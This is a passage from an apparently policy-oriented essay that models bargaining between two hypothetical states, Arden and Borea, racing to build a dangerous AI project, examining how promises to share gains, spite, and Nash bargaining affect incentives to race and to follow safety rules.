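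If Borea kept 0.9, its victory would be worth −0.05 to Arden even if Borea were certain to honor its promise. A spiteful Arden therefore wants a promise that leaves Borea with less, but Borea would be more tempted to break it. Borea gains 0.3 by breaking a promise that leaves it with 0.7, and only 0.1 by breaking one that leaves it with 0.9, so the penalty for breaking the first promise has to be three times as large.

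Shared goals have the same weakness, because a spiteful Arden doesn't want Borea to flourish. Ord says that people with opposite views on one issue can still trade if they are not directly opposed on some other issue. If Arden values every loss to Borea as much as a gain of its own, there is no such issue.

### Rewarding the reckless

Promises to share could encourage the behaviour that makes the race dangerous. Under Nash's rule, Arden increases its share from 0.5 to 0.86 by raising its chance of winning from 50% to 90% before the talks, so it has a strong reason to race until the last moment. A weaker state might start a dangerous project just so that others would pay it to stop. In Ord's smaller example of this problem, someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat starts eating it in the hope that vegetarians will pay him to stop. Ord replies that people would stop making such offers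 if they believed the offers were making things worse. His reply is less reassuring when the project could kill everyone, because refusing to pay might be too dangerous.

A better reply is that guaranteeing the loser an outcome also makes winning less important. In the mutual promise described earlier, the winner gets 0.9 and the loser 0.4, a difference of 0.5, compared with 1.5 without the promise. Each side therefore has much less reason to take risks to get ahead. If the two sides fix the shares early and base them on something like population, which a faster AI project can't change, they also have less incentive to race before the talks.

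States could make part of each share depend on obeying safety rules, but a state that broke the rules should lose only money. If it also lost its protection from conquest, its enmity would go back above 1, and it would again prefer racing at any risk to yielding.
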